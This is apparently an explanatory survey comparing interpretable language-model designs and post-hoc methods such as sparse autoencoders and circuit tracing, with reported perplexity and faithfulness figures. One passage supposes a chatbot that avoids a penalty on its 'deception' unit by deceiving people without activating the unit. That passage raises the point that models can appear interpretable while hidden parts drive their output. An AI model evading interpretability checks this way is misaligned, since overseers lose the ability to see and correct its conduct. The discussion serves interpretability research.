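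More training didn't steadily improve the metrics within Steerling-8B either. The match between names and promoted tokens peaked near 4 in the first third of pretraining and ended at 3.73. The overlap between the known and unknown parts stayed low for most of the run and then rose sharply, which the researchers attribute to heavy masking and the declining use of true labels. Part of the rise could also reflect longer vectors, because doubling the length of both parts would multiply the overlap measure by 16 even if they were no more closely related.

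None of the four metrics measures the share of named concepts alone or the amount of leakage, so even steady improvement on them would not resolve the main uncertainties. A larger model could score better on all four while more of its words depended on unknown concepts.

### Steering as a causal test

Steering can test whether changing a concept changes the text in the way you'd expect from its name, which the exact sum can't. Steering Steerling-8B means adding the concept's embedding to the hidden state at every unfilled position, in every layer from a chosen one onward. A language model then separately scores the concept's presence and the text's quality, each from 0 to 2.

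Madsen and colleagues combined the average scores by taking their harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. They compared steering against a prompt containing the concept's name and description, using 72 randomly chosen concepts.

| | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained model, prompted | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
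| Pretrained model, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

The rise in the concept score from 0.033 to 1.072 is the best evidence that many embeddings roughly match the concepts they are named after. Random vectors would almost certainly not produce such a rise. Prompting still had the better combined score because it produced much better text.

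The pretrained model also failed on about a third of the less frequent concepts, where adding the concept's embedding did not activate its own detector at any strength. Pretraining had evidently not coordinated the two. Madsen and colleagues explain that pretraining never included such additions, so steering broke their validity condition.

Smaller edits give more reliable evidence, because switching off a single concept leaves the model close to its normal state, in which nearly all concepts are inactive. In the scaling experiments, training also randomly dropped the known concepts at a rate of 0.1, so those models had some training without them.

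In the four steering phases of mid-training, the researchers used text labeled with concepts token by token, and added a concept's embedding at the tokens that expressed it. One loss rewarded the model for activating the concept's detector, and another for assigning high probability to words with high lift for that concept. At the end of mid-training, the combined score was 1.148, close to the pretrained model's 1.156 with a prompt. The researchers give no score for the mid-trained model with a prompt, and mid-training might have improved that score too.

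Only part of that gain came from the steering phases. In a controlled comparison of two shorter runs, the combined score was 1.088 without them and 1.189 with them. The phases mainly taught the model to write more fluently when steered. The quality of steered text rose from 0.989 to 1.139, while the concept score rose only from 1.208 to 1.244.

Successful steering doesn't confirm the explanation of a token generated without steering. Adding a vector in earlier layers changes everything the later layers compute, so the concepts' contributions at the output don't predict the effect of steering. After the steering phases of training, the test is even weaker evidence of how the model normally uses its concepts, because training directly rewarded the model for responding to steering.

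Suppression is harder to interpret. The program pushes the hidden state away from the concept and also directly lowers the logit of every token that the concept's embedding promotes, whether or not the concept was active. If words about publishing disappear from the text, the cause may be the lowered logits, which can block those words even when the model would have produced them without using the concept.

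### Can training on explanations make them misleading?

A more general objection is that rewarding a model during training for activations that match human labels may make it look interpretable while other parts of the model determine its output. An inspection is most informative when the model was not trained to pass it. In Steerling-8B, the "football" unit could activate on every football report, as its label requires, while the unknown concepts and the residual determined the words.

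The danger is greatest when training rewards a particular activation. Suppose developers penalised a chatbot whenever its "deception" unit became active. The chatbot could avoid the penalty by being honest or by deceiving people without activating the unit. The concept loss instead increases both when the unit stays off during a passage about deception and when it activates during a passage unrelated to deception. The labels also describe the training text rather than the model's own conduct, so hiding what the model detects would not lower this loss. People fix the unit's meaning in advance and can check it against new text, unlike a feature that someone names after training.

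This is a good defence of the detectors, but it doesn't show that the model relies on them. Without adversarial training, the Concept Bottleneck LLM's neurons detected their labelled concepts almost as well, yet often had little influence on the text. Madsen and colleagues can reply that their other losses and residual dropout encourage the model to use its concept module, but these don't favour named concepts over unknown ones. They also don't report the share contributed by named concepts, which would settle the question.

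The objection also applies to their metrics. Training reduces the concept loss and the overlap between known and unknown concepts, and it encourages a high concept contribution. Pretraining did not reward the match between a concept's name and the tokens it promotes, but the steering phases then did. Good scores therefore show that training achieved its targets, but tests that played no part in training, such as predicting gender from the "sports" activation, would be better evidence that the explanations are true.

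## Can other transparent designs match ordinary models?

Steerling-8B learned its named concepts from labels. In other transparent designs, readable units emerge during training and people describe them afterwards. Without concept labels in training, a model can't learn to imitate them, but someone still has to check that the descriptions fit the units.

The designs also place the readable part at different points in the network. A readable part at the output can explain a token's score, while one deeper in the network can show how the model processed the text before scoring any tokens.

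### Sums of word senses

Backpack language models are the closest relatives of the additive concept layer. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, give every token in the vocabulary 16 sense vectors, which stay the same in every text. To predict the next token, the model adds up the sense vectors of all the tokens so far, multiplying each by a weight that depends on the context. The logit of a candidate token $y$ is

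$$\ell_y = \sum_{j}\sum_{s=1}^{16} \alpha_{j,s}\; C(x^j)_s^\top W_y,$$

where $C(x^j)_s$ is sense $s$ of the $j$-th token and $\alpha_{j,s}$ is its weight. Each term is the exact contribution of one sense of one earlier word, and there is no residual.

The senses have no labels, so a person interprets each one by listing the tokens whose logits it raises most. One sense of "science" promotes "fiction" and "fictional", another promotes "replication" and "citation", and another promotes "settled". The senses differ from those in a dictionary; for example, the third sense of a word often promotes tokens that tend to come right after it, such as "cutter" after "pizza", "rate" after "interest", and "same" or "rest" after "the".

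In the football report, a sense of "87" could promote "th" in the same way, and a reader would understand the explanation at once.

However, the full explanation is very long. With a context of 512 tokens, each prediction is a sum of up to 8,192 contributions, compared with at most 160 concepts in Steerling-8B. In *Differential Backpack Language Models*, Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short list of contributions would be enough. At 300 positions in held-out text, they found the ten contributions that mattered most to the logit of the correct token. Removing all ten lowered that token's log-probability by 3.7 nats, which cuts its probability to about a fortieth. Removing ten random contributions lowered the log-probability by 0.01 nats. When they kept only the top ten, the loss rose by 1.2 nats, compared with 7.8 nats when they kept ten random ones.

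The test is somewhat generous, since contributions chosen for their effect on the correct token will tend to favour it. Still, it shows that a list of contributions short enough to read can account for much of a prediction. Nobody has shown this for the named concepts in Steerling-8B.

An ordinary transformer computes a Backpack's weights, and that computation remains unexplained. In Hewitt and colleagues' largest model, the transformer has 124 million of the 170 million parameters. A user could see that a sense of "striker" raised the logit of "goal", but not why the context gave that sense a large weight.

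A sense vector is the same in every text, so editing it has a similar effect everywhere. Hewitt and colleagues altered the senses of "MacBook" to associate it with HP, and the model then wrote about HP's computers. For each of 20 profession nouns, Skianis and colleagues reversed the influence of the most gendered sense. In a 170-million-parameter model, this reduced the gap between the log-probabilities of "he" and "she" by 39.7% in six test sentences and changed perplexity on ordinary text by less than 0.004.

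### What the sense vectors cost

Hewitt and colleagues report that their largest Backpack, with 170 million parameters, matches an ordinary transformer with 124 million, at a perplexity of 20.1 against 20.2. They describe the 37% increase in parameters as a tax for interpretability. The Backpack still scored lower on BLiMP, a test of whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, with 76.3% against 81.9%.

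Shorter explanations made predictions worse. In a smaller Backpack, perplexity rose from 24.1 with 64 senses per word to 26.0 with 16, 29.3 with four and 38.6 with one.

Skianis and colleagues made the fairer comparison by giving the transformer as many parameters as the Backpack:

| Perplexity | 70 million parameters (Wikipedia articles) | 350 million parameters (web text) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 21.09 | 18.02 |
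| Original Backpack | 24.60 | 20.48 |
| Differential Backpack | 23.52 | 19.96 |

At equal size, the original Backpack's perplexity is 17% higher than an ordinary model's among the smaller models and 14% higher among the larger ones. The differential Backpack, an improved version, reduces the gap to about 11% in both cases. The smaller and larger comparisons use different text, so they don't show whether the gap shrinks with scale.

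The improvement comes from allowing negative weights. In the original design, the context can ignore a sense but can't reverse its effect on a token. Skianis and colleagues compute each weight as the difference between two attention patterns, so it can fall below zero. When "bank" appears in a financial context, its river sense has a weight of −0.50, compared with +0.06 in the original design. If that sense would raise the logit of "boat" by 4 at a weight of 1 (an invented figure), the new model lowers the logit by 2, while the old one raises it by 0.24.

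The example is not typical. When Skianis and colleagues removed the negative weights from a trained model, its predictions collapsed, and the damage was slightly greater after words with a single meaning than after words with many. The model uses subtraction everywhere, not only to rule out the wrong sense of a word.

They also tested whether the remaining gap came from requiring contributions to add up, by passing the sum through a further nonlinear network before the output head. This lowered the differential Backpack's perplexity by only 0.43, or 18% of its gap to the transformer, and the contributions then missed the true logits by about two thirds of their size.

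Most of the gap comes from depth. The sense vectors take up parameters that the ordinary model uses for layers, so the smaller Backpack has 8 layers and the transformer of equal size has 14. An ordinary 8-layer transformer has a perplexity of 23.38, barely better than the differential Backpack's 23.52. The 19 million extra parameters that make the Backpack readable therefore make its predictions only slightly worse.

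That is encouraging for additive explanations in general. However, a larger model needs to recall facts, and a Backpack can express them only by combining fixed vectors for the words in its context. Neither study included a Backpack with more than 350 million parameters, so it is unknown how much performance a model of Steerling-8B's size would lose with this design.

### Prototypes in place of attention

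At each token, a transformer uses attention to compute how relevant every earlier token is and collects information from them accordingly. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) replaces attention with 32 channels in each layer. Each channel has a prototype, a learned vector that determines what information enters and leaves the channel.

When the model reads a token, it compares the token's vector with all 32 prototypes and divides the token's information among the channels according to similarity. Each channel keeps a running average in which older tokens gradually fade. To use the context, the model compares the current token with the prototypes again and draws most from the channels that match. For channel $k$ at position $i$,

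$$m_{k,i} = \frac{\sum_{j<i} \beta_k^{\,i-j}\, w_{k,j}\, V x_j}{\sum_{j<i} \beta_k^{\,i-j}\, w_{k,j}}, \qquad y_i = U\sum_{k=1}^{32} r_{k,i}\, m_{k,i}.$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector for token $j$, $w_{k,j}$ is the share of it that goes into channel $k$, and $r_{k,i}$ is the share of the output that comes from that channel. $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices. The number $\beta_k$ sets how fast a token's influence in the channel fades. At 0.5, the influence halves with every new token, and at 0.99 it takes about 69 tokens to halve.

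Because a channel holds only an average, unrelated material in the same channel blurs together. This pushes training towards sorting related material into the same channel, and many prototypes come to represent something a person can name. Yordanov and colleagues found one that responds to stories about school, one for words about women and one for New Zealand. Channels that forget quickly tend to handle punctuation and short function words.

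To test how well the labels fit, Yordanov and colleagues gave a language model the ten passages that activated each prototype most and asked it to rate how clearly one theme stood out, from 1 to 10. The prototypes averaged 6.5. Features that a sparse autoencoder found in an ordinary transformer averaged 5.9 or 5.5, depending on how the researchers selected them, and a meaningless control got 3.2. But the same model found an average of nearly four unrelated themes per prototype, so a label such as "women" describes only part of what a typical prototype does. The researchers warn against trusting the labels too far.

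Disabling a prototype usually has the expected effect. Disabling the one for women lowered the probability of the word "women" in test sentences by up to 16.6%, but by only 3.1% on average. The average fall was 10.0% for "New Zealand" and 0.7% for "mental". The edits had little effect on other text, where perplexity mostly changed by less than 1%.

The matched comparison was between a Prototype Transformer and an ordinary transformer in the style of Llama 3. Both had 12 layers and the same width, which implies roughly 40 million parameters, and both were trained on the same 250 million tokens of web text. The Prototype Transformer's test perplexity was 29.5, 14% higher than the ordinary transformer's 25.8.

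In smaller versions of both models, the penalty grew from about 15% with 256 tokens of context to 34% with 2,048. The Prototype Transformer has to fit the information from the whole context into 32 averages, which is a serious handicap for a chatbot that needs information from the start of a conversation. Doubling the model's width removed most of the penalty but made the model larger than its baseline. However, the computation needed for each new token doesn't increase as the text gets longer, and with 32,000 tokens of context the Prototype Transformer generated text faster than the ordinary model.

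Other tests gave mixed results. When a language model compared samples from the Prototype Transformer and the ordinary model, the Prototype Transformer earned a rating advantage that corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons. But after fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, it averaged 67.6 against the ordinary model's 71.6.

A reader can see which channels the model used before it wrote "Leeds", but this doesn't explain the token's score. Ordinary feed-forward layers then transform the result, and some of the information bypasses the prototypes, so the prototype contributions don't add up to the logit.

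*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) describes a smaller change. In an ordinary transformer, the attention and feed-forward layers all add their results to the same vector, so it is hard to tell which layer supplied what. Kerce and Fox keep two vectors, one for each kind of layer, and restrict how the attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, exchange information. With 29 million parameters, completely separate heads raised the validation loss by 8%, and heads that could exchange a limited amount of information raised it by 2.5%. At a loss of 3 nats, these increases would mean perplexities 27% and 8% higher. As with the Prototype Transformer, the reader can see the route that information took, but not how much each part contributed to the token.

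### Removing most of the connections

In an ordinary network, nearly every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so tracing why one neuron is active soon involves much of the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI with most of these connections removed. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

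They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, a program deleted as much of the model as it could while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15 nats, or about an 86% probability for the right answer. The remaining part of the model is the circuit for that task. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar overall loss.

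One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and a person can follow it from start to finish:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the current position.
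3. A positive value raises the logit of the double mark, and a negative value raises that of the single one.

The circuit explains much more than a list of contributions would. A concept layer might show that "double quotation mark" added 3 to the logit, but the circuit also shows how the network computed which mark was needed.

The circuits also led to testable predictions. One model must close a nested list with two brackets rather than one, and Gao and colleagues found that it does this by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text so far. If so, a very long list should dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with only one bracket. The complete model did make this mistake on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This kind of test is far more demanding than checking that a sum of contributions equals the logit.

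Gao and colleagues examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. They could only partly explain the third, which tracks the type of a variable. To delete a part of the model, they fixed it at its average activation. A stricter test would replace that activation with other values from normal operation, and they acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass such tests.

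A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary model of similar ability, both to train and to run. As a rough comparison, training an ordinary autoregressive model with a hundredth of the compute raises its loss by about a third, according to the curve that Madsen and colleagues fitted to such models.

Better software could remove some of the inefficiency but not most of it. Graphics processors get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second in the units built for this and about 60 trillion in its other units. The faster units are poorly suited to models whose nonzero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues conclude that training an interpretable frontier model this way will be infeasible.

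For a given number of nonzero weights, a larger, sparser model is both more capable and easier to read, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still lists both this limit and the compute requirement as unsolved problems. Researchers have made more progress on reading existing models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be understood individually.

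Gao and colleagues consider it more realistic to use sparse models to study ordinary ones. They trained a small sparse model alongside an ordinary one and learned to translate between their hidden states. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the ordinary model, it became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second, similar experiment worked less well.

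### Predicting another model's features

The designs so far all restrict the network in some way. *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta, 2025) introduces continuous concept mixing, which adds something to the network instead.

It starts from a finished model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder that divides GPT-2's hidden states into features. For each token in the training text, a program estimates which features did most to help GPT-2 predict the next token. The new model has to predict those features from its own hidden state, partway through its layers. It then compresses its predictions into a single vector $c_t$ and inserts this vector into the sequence after the hidden state $h_t$ it came from:

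$$h_1, c_1, h_2, c_2, \dots, h_t, c_t$$

The remaining layers process the longer sequence and predict the next token.

Tack and colleagues' model with features had lower perplexity than an ordinary model at every size they tested. With 1.38 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, its perplexity was 13.9, compared with 14.3 for the ordinary model. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks of common sense and simple science was 49.7%, compared with 48.7%. In a longer run of up to 200 billion tokens, it matched the ordinary model's performance with 21.5% fewer tokens.

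Fewer tokens do not necessarily mean less compute. The inserted vectors double the length of the sequence in all the layers that follow, and Tack and colleagues state that their model uses more operations than the ordinary one. Using 21.5% fewer tokens reduces total compute only if each token takes less than about 27% more compute. If the layers after the insertion account for more than about a quarter of the model's compute, there is no saving, even before counting the compute needed to run GPT-2 to produce the labels.

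Extra computation can't explain the whole improvement, however. At 69 million parameters, the model with features did better than one in which Tack and colleagues inserted learned vectors containing no features, although both used about the same amount of computation. Training a model to imitate GPT-2's predictions, the usual way of learning from it, wasn't enough either, and gave a perplexity of 14.2 at 1.38 billion parameters.

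The method does little to explain a token. A reader can look up which features the model predicted before it wrote "Leeds", if someone has described those features. But the later layers combine them with the ordinary hidden states in nonlinear ways, so nobody can say how much a feature added to the token's logit. The later layers can also predict the token from the ordinary hidden states alone. In a model with 386 million parameters, 5.8% of the features had almost no weight in the compressed vector, so the model could predict one of these with confidence and then not use it.

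The predicted features do have some effect on the text. When Tack and colleagues amplified a feature for website addresses after a prompt about the best platform for buying tickets, the model named Ticketmaster.com. They give a handful of such examples and don't measure how often steering works.

The lower perplexity shows that features from one model can help to train another. It isn't evidence that a model can give readable explanations without performing worse, because the features never have to account for this model's predictions.

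### How the designs compare

The table shows perplexity relative to an ordinary transformer. The comparisons hold different things equal, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| Design | What a person can read | Largest scale compared | Perplexity against the ordinary model | Held equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Backpack | senses of earlier words | 350 million parameters | 14% higher | parameters |
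| Differential Backpack | the same, with negative weights | 350 million | 11% higher | parameters |
| Prototype Transformer | 32 channels per layer | about 40 million (estimated) | 14% higher | width, depth and text |
| Dual-Stream Transformer | separate routes for information | 29 million | about 8% to 27% higher (at an assumed loss of 3 nats) | – |
| Weight-sparse transformer | small circuits | tens of millions of nonzero weights | equal, with 100 to 1,000 times the compute | ability |
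| Continuous concept mixing | features predicted partway through | 1.38 billion | 3% lower | parameters and text |

Only the Backpacks split every token's logit completely into readable parts. Their penalty of 11% to 14% is not directly comparable with the 20% or more estimated for the autoregressive concept models of Madsen and colleagues, because that estimate is for equal compute. The parts are also less convenient to read, because they describe the typical associations of each earlier word, and readers cannot look up a concept such as "illness" by name.

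Researchers have traced the full computation from input to choice of token only in the weight-sparse models, and only for a few narrow choices in Python code. They can follow parts of the computation in the Prototype and Dual-Stream Transformers, but the final score is as opaque as in an ordinary model.

Continuous concept mixing is the only design in the table tested beyond a billion parameters, and the only one that clearly beat its baseline at equal size, but it explains the least about each token. The designs that explain more have so far been tested only at sizes where even an ordinary transformer would make a poor chatbot. None of the models in these studies was trained to answer users' questions.

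## Can an ordinary chatbot be explained token by token after training?

Most of the designs above make a model easier to explain by changing it, and most of them also make it worse at predicting text. The main alternative is post-hoc explanation, which leaves the chatbot and its output unchanged. But a post-hoc explanation only approximates the computation, and it may miss the part that determined the token.

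### Rewriting a hidden state as features

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that copies a hidden state by way of a short list of active units called features. Its encoder takes the hidden state $h$ and computes an activation $z_j$ for each feature. Its decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction $d_j$, a learned vector as long as the hidden state, and adds up the results:

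$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_j z_j\, d_j.$$

Training sets the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the offsets $b$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ along with the directions. The autoencoder usually has many more features than $h$ has numbers, but nearly all of them are at zero for any one token. The standard loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|.$$

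The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second rewards few and small activations. Without the second term, the autoencoder could copy $h$ perfectly using features as unreadable as the original numbers. The penalty has the side effect of shrinking useful activations too. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest activations. (This OpenAI paper came out a year before the company's work on weight-sparse transformers.)

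No one specifies which features the autoencoder learns. After training, a person or a language model looks at the passages that activate a feature and describes what they have in common.

If researchers fit an autoencoder to the final hidden state, each logit splits much as it does in Steerling-8B:

$$\ell_y = b^\top W_y + \underbrace{\sum_j z_j\, d_j^\top W_y}_{\text{features}} + \underbrace{(h - \hat{h})^\top W_y}_{\text{reconstruction error}}.$$

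In the earlier example, the hidden state was $(2.0, 1.4)$ and the row for "hospital" was $(1.5, 1.0)$, which gave a logit of 4.4. Suppose an autoencoder with $b = 0$ represents that state by one feature, "medical emergencies", with direction $(0.8, 0.6)$ and activation 2.0. The reconstruction is $(1.6, 1.2)$, and the feature contributes 3.6 to the logit. The reconstruction error contributes the other 0.8, just as the residual in Steerling-8B makes up any shortfall.

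Researchers usually choose an earlier layer, where the features are less specialised for predicting the next token. The later layers transform these features nonlinearly, so a feature no longer makes a fixed contribution to each logit. To measure how much a feature affects a token, researchers have to change the feature and run the rest of the network.

### What the copy leaves out

The reconstruction error does no harm while the chatbot runs normally, because the chatbot still uses the original hidden state $h$. To measure how much the features miss, researchers replace $h$ with the copy $\hat{h}$, run the remaining layers, and see how much the loss rises. The trade-off between fluency and explanation remains in a new form, because the chatbot loses fluency when it relies only on the features.

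Gao and colleagues ran this test on GPT-4, using a 16-million-feature autoencoder trained on 40 billion tokens. They fitted it to a single layer, five sixths of the way through the network. With the autoencoder's copy in place, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% as much compute. Madsen and colleagues fitted a curve to much smaller autoregressive models, and on that curve a tenfold cut in compute raises the loss by about 15%. Nobody knows whether that rate applies to GPT-4.

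The same result looks much better on another common measure, which compares the rise in loss from using the autoencoder's copy of a layer with the rise from setting the whole layer to zero. On this scale, the GPT-4 autoencoder scored 98.2%. But zeroing a layer does so much damage that almost any copy looks good by comparison. If zeroing the layer raised the loss by 10 nats (an invented figure), the missing 1.8% would be 0.18 nats, enough to raise perplexity by 20%.

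More features reduce the reconstruction error, but a low error doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could give every possible hidden state its own feature. It would then reconstruct each state perfectly with one active feature per token, but the features would explain nothing. Such an autoencoder is the post-hoc equivalent of a concept library that includes "the next token is Leeds".

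More recent autoencoders still leave substantial error. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with about 160 features active per token. These captured 85% to 89% of the variance in two layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and 81% in a layer of Llama-3-8B. Variance is an imperfect measure of what matters for a token because it gives more weight to larger components of the hidden state, and a small component might be all that distinguishes "th" from "st" after a number.

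### Replacing whole computations

A sparse autoencoder can show that a feature is present in a hidden state, but not how the network computed it. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda use transcoders to address this. A transcoder predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input through sparse features, so it can stand in for the layer. On models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders in sparsity, faithfulness and readability.

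At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the method to all the feed-forward layers of a model at once. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature takes its input from one layer and contributes to the outputs of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the vector entering layer $\ell$, the features $a^\ell$ and the predicted output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

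$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero. The loss, like an autoencoder's, combines squared error with a penalty for active features, but the error is summed over the layers.

Replacing the real feed-forward outputs with these predictions produces a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested one with 10 million features on a small 18-layer model, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. They used only prompts where the original's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%. The figure for ordinary text could be higher, because the test left out easy tokens, or lower, because it also left out the original's mistakes, which are probably harder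 to match. Either way, a chatbot that ran on the features alone would soon write something different from the original.

To explain a particular token, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model. They add back the reconstruction errors for that prompt and reuse the original model's attention patterns. The output then matches the original model's exactly, for the same reason that Steerling-8B's parts always add up to its hidden state. In the resulting graph, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, prompt tokens and error terms.

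One of their graphs explains how a model completes the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group" when the prompt already supplies the N. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote each word's first letter in the right position. These then activate features for the output "DAG", which raise its logit. Features that respond to being inside an acronym also raise it.

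The errors limit how much of a graph is readable. In one representative graph, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to tokens in the prompt, and the rest began at error terms, which have no inputs and no description. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were errors, so the graph couldn't show why the model refused.

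Keeping the attention patterns fixed also means that the graph doesn't show why the model attended to a particular earlier token. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the graph attributes the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to it because it came after "Aunt". Similarly, when a model correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it had copied the letter of the right option, but not how it had identified 1945 as the right answer.

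Even a feature that fits well may not work the way the original network does. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer show a chain of seven steps among Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder collapses the chain into features at the first layer, which is easier to read but wrong if the network uses the intermediate steps. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to features in the local replacement model and in the original network. The effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over subsequent layers.

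This is also not yet a practical way to explain a whole reply. Even after automatic pruning, the graph for one token often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and a 300-token reply would need 300 such graphs.

### Do random features score as well?

Korznikov and colleagues studied a real counterpart to the random "illness" vector in the earlier thought experiment. They asked whether autoencoders with random parts would pass the tests researchers use to show that features are meaningful.

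The first test used artificial hidden states made from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions occurred far more often than others, as concepts do in real text, four types of autoencoder all captured 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all among the most frequent, and the best recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct hidden states fairly accurately even when most of its features are wrong.

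For real hidden states nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted versions:

- In one, the feature directions stayed fixed at random values, and training adjusted only the rest.
- Another let the directions move, but kept each one close to its random starting point.
- The last fixed the encoder at random, so that chance determined which texts tended to activate a feature.

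The table gives average results for one common type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how accurately the best single feature identifies a concept such as sentiment, and guessing would score 0.50. Editing measures whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still states that Parisians speak French.

| | Variance captured | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
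| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In another test, one language model described each feature and a second used the description to predict which passages would activate that feature. The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90, and the one whose directions were kept near random scored about 0.88.

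Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders. Their headline figures use the best baseline for each test, but no single baseline matches the autoencoders on every test. Across 30 comparisons on two models, the trained autoencoders were significantly better at capturing variance in all 30, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20.

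The baseline that did best overall was also far from random. Its encoder was fully trained, and each of its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting point. That is enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to the start, whereas two random directions in a space this large typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

They are right, however, on the narrower point that a good score on these tests is weak evidence that the features are real. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will track sentiment by chance. The description test compares passages that activate a feature with random ones, so a vague description can pass it. Gao and colleagues had already noted a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop" but scored well under the broader description "stop".

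Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) also support this. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, they trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights and got features about as readable as those from trained transformers. The later version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026), limits the claim to "many settings".

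Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal of Korznikov and colleagues, but two papers help interpret their result. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the benchmark suite that supplied the probing and editing tests. He recommends abandoning two of its other metrics and finds the rest noisier than researchers had assumed. Noisy tests can hide real differences between trained and random features. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) reports that in a vision model, trained autoencoders always copied the hidden state better than ones with random directions, and used fewer active features.

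A random baseline gives the lowest score to expect on these tests. For a high score to compare against, Liu and colleagues propose training a classifier on labelled examples of each concept and checking how close the best feature comes to the classifier's performance.

### The two routes compared

| | Built-in concepts (Steerling-8B) | Post-hoc features |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency of the chatbot | probably somewhat lower than an ordinary model's | unchanged |
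| What the explanation omits | the residual | the reconstruction error |
| Units across training runs | same names each time | often different features |
| Labelling | 1.5 trillion tokens, before training | up to millions of features, afterwards |
| Existing chatbots | require retraining | need only access to their hidden states |

The post-hoc approach is clearly better for fluency, but the published figures don't allow a fair comparison of how much of the prediction each approach explains. The completeness score of 0.80 that Ameisen and colleagues give their representative graph isn't comparable to Steerling-8B's average concept contribution of 0.876, because completeness measures influence throughout the network, while concept contribution covers only the output head. Both figures also include units that nobody has described. A fair test would remove the residual from Steerling-8B and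 the reconstruction error from an autoencoder on a similar ordinary model, then compare the losses. It would also have to account for each model's starting loss, since the concept model's may be higher.

Built-in concepts are more stable than an autoencoder's features, at least in name, because their library is fixed before training. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes cases in which the autoencoder's copy seemed to have stopped getting more accurate, yet the features from different runs were hardly more alike than random directions. Those runs had limited compute, so longer training might make the features more consistent. The title of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also suggests that groups of features may recur even when single ones don't.

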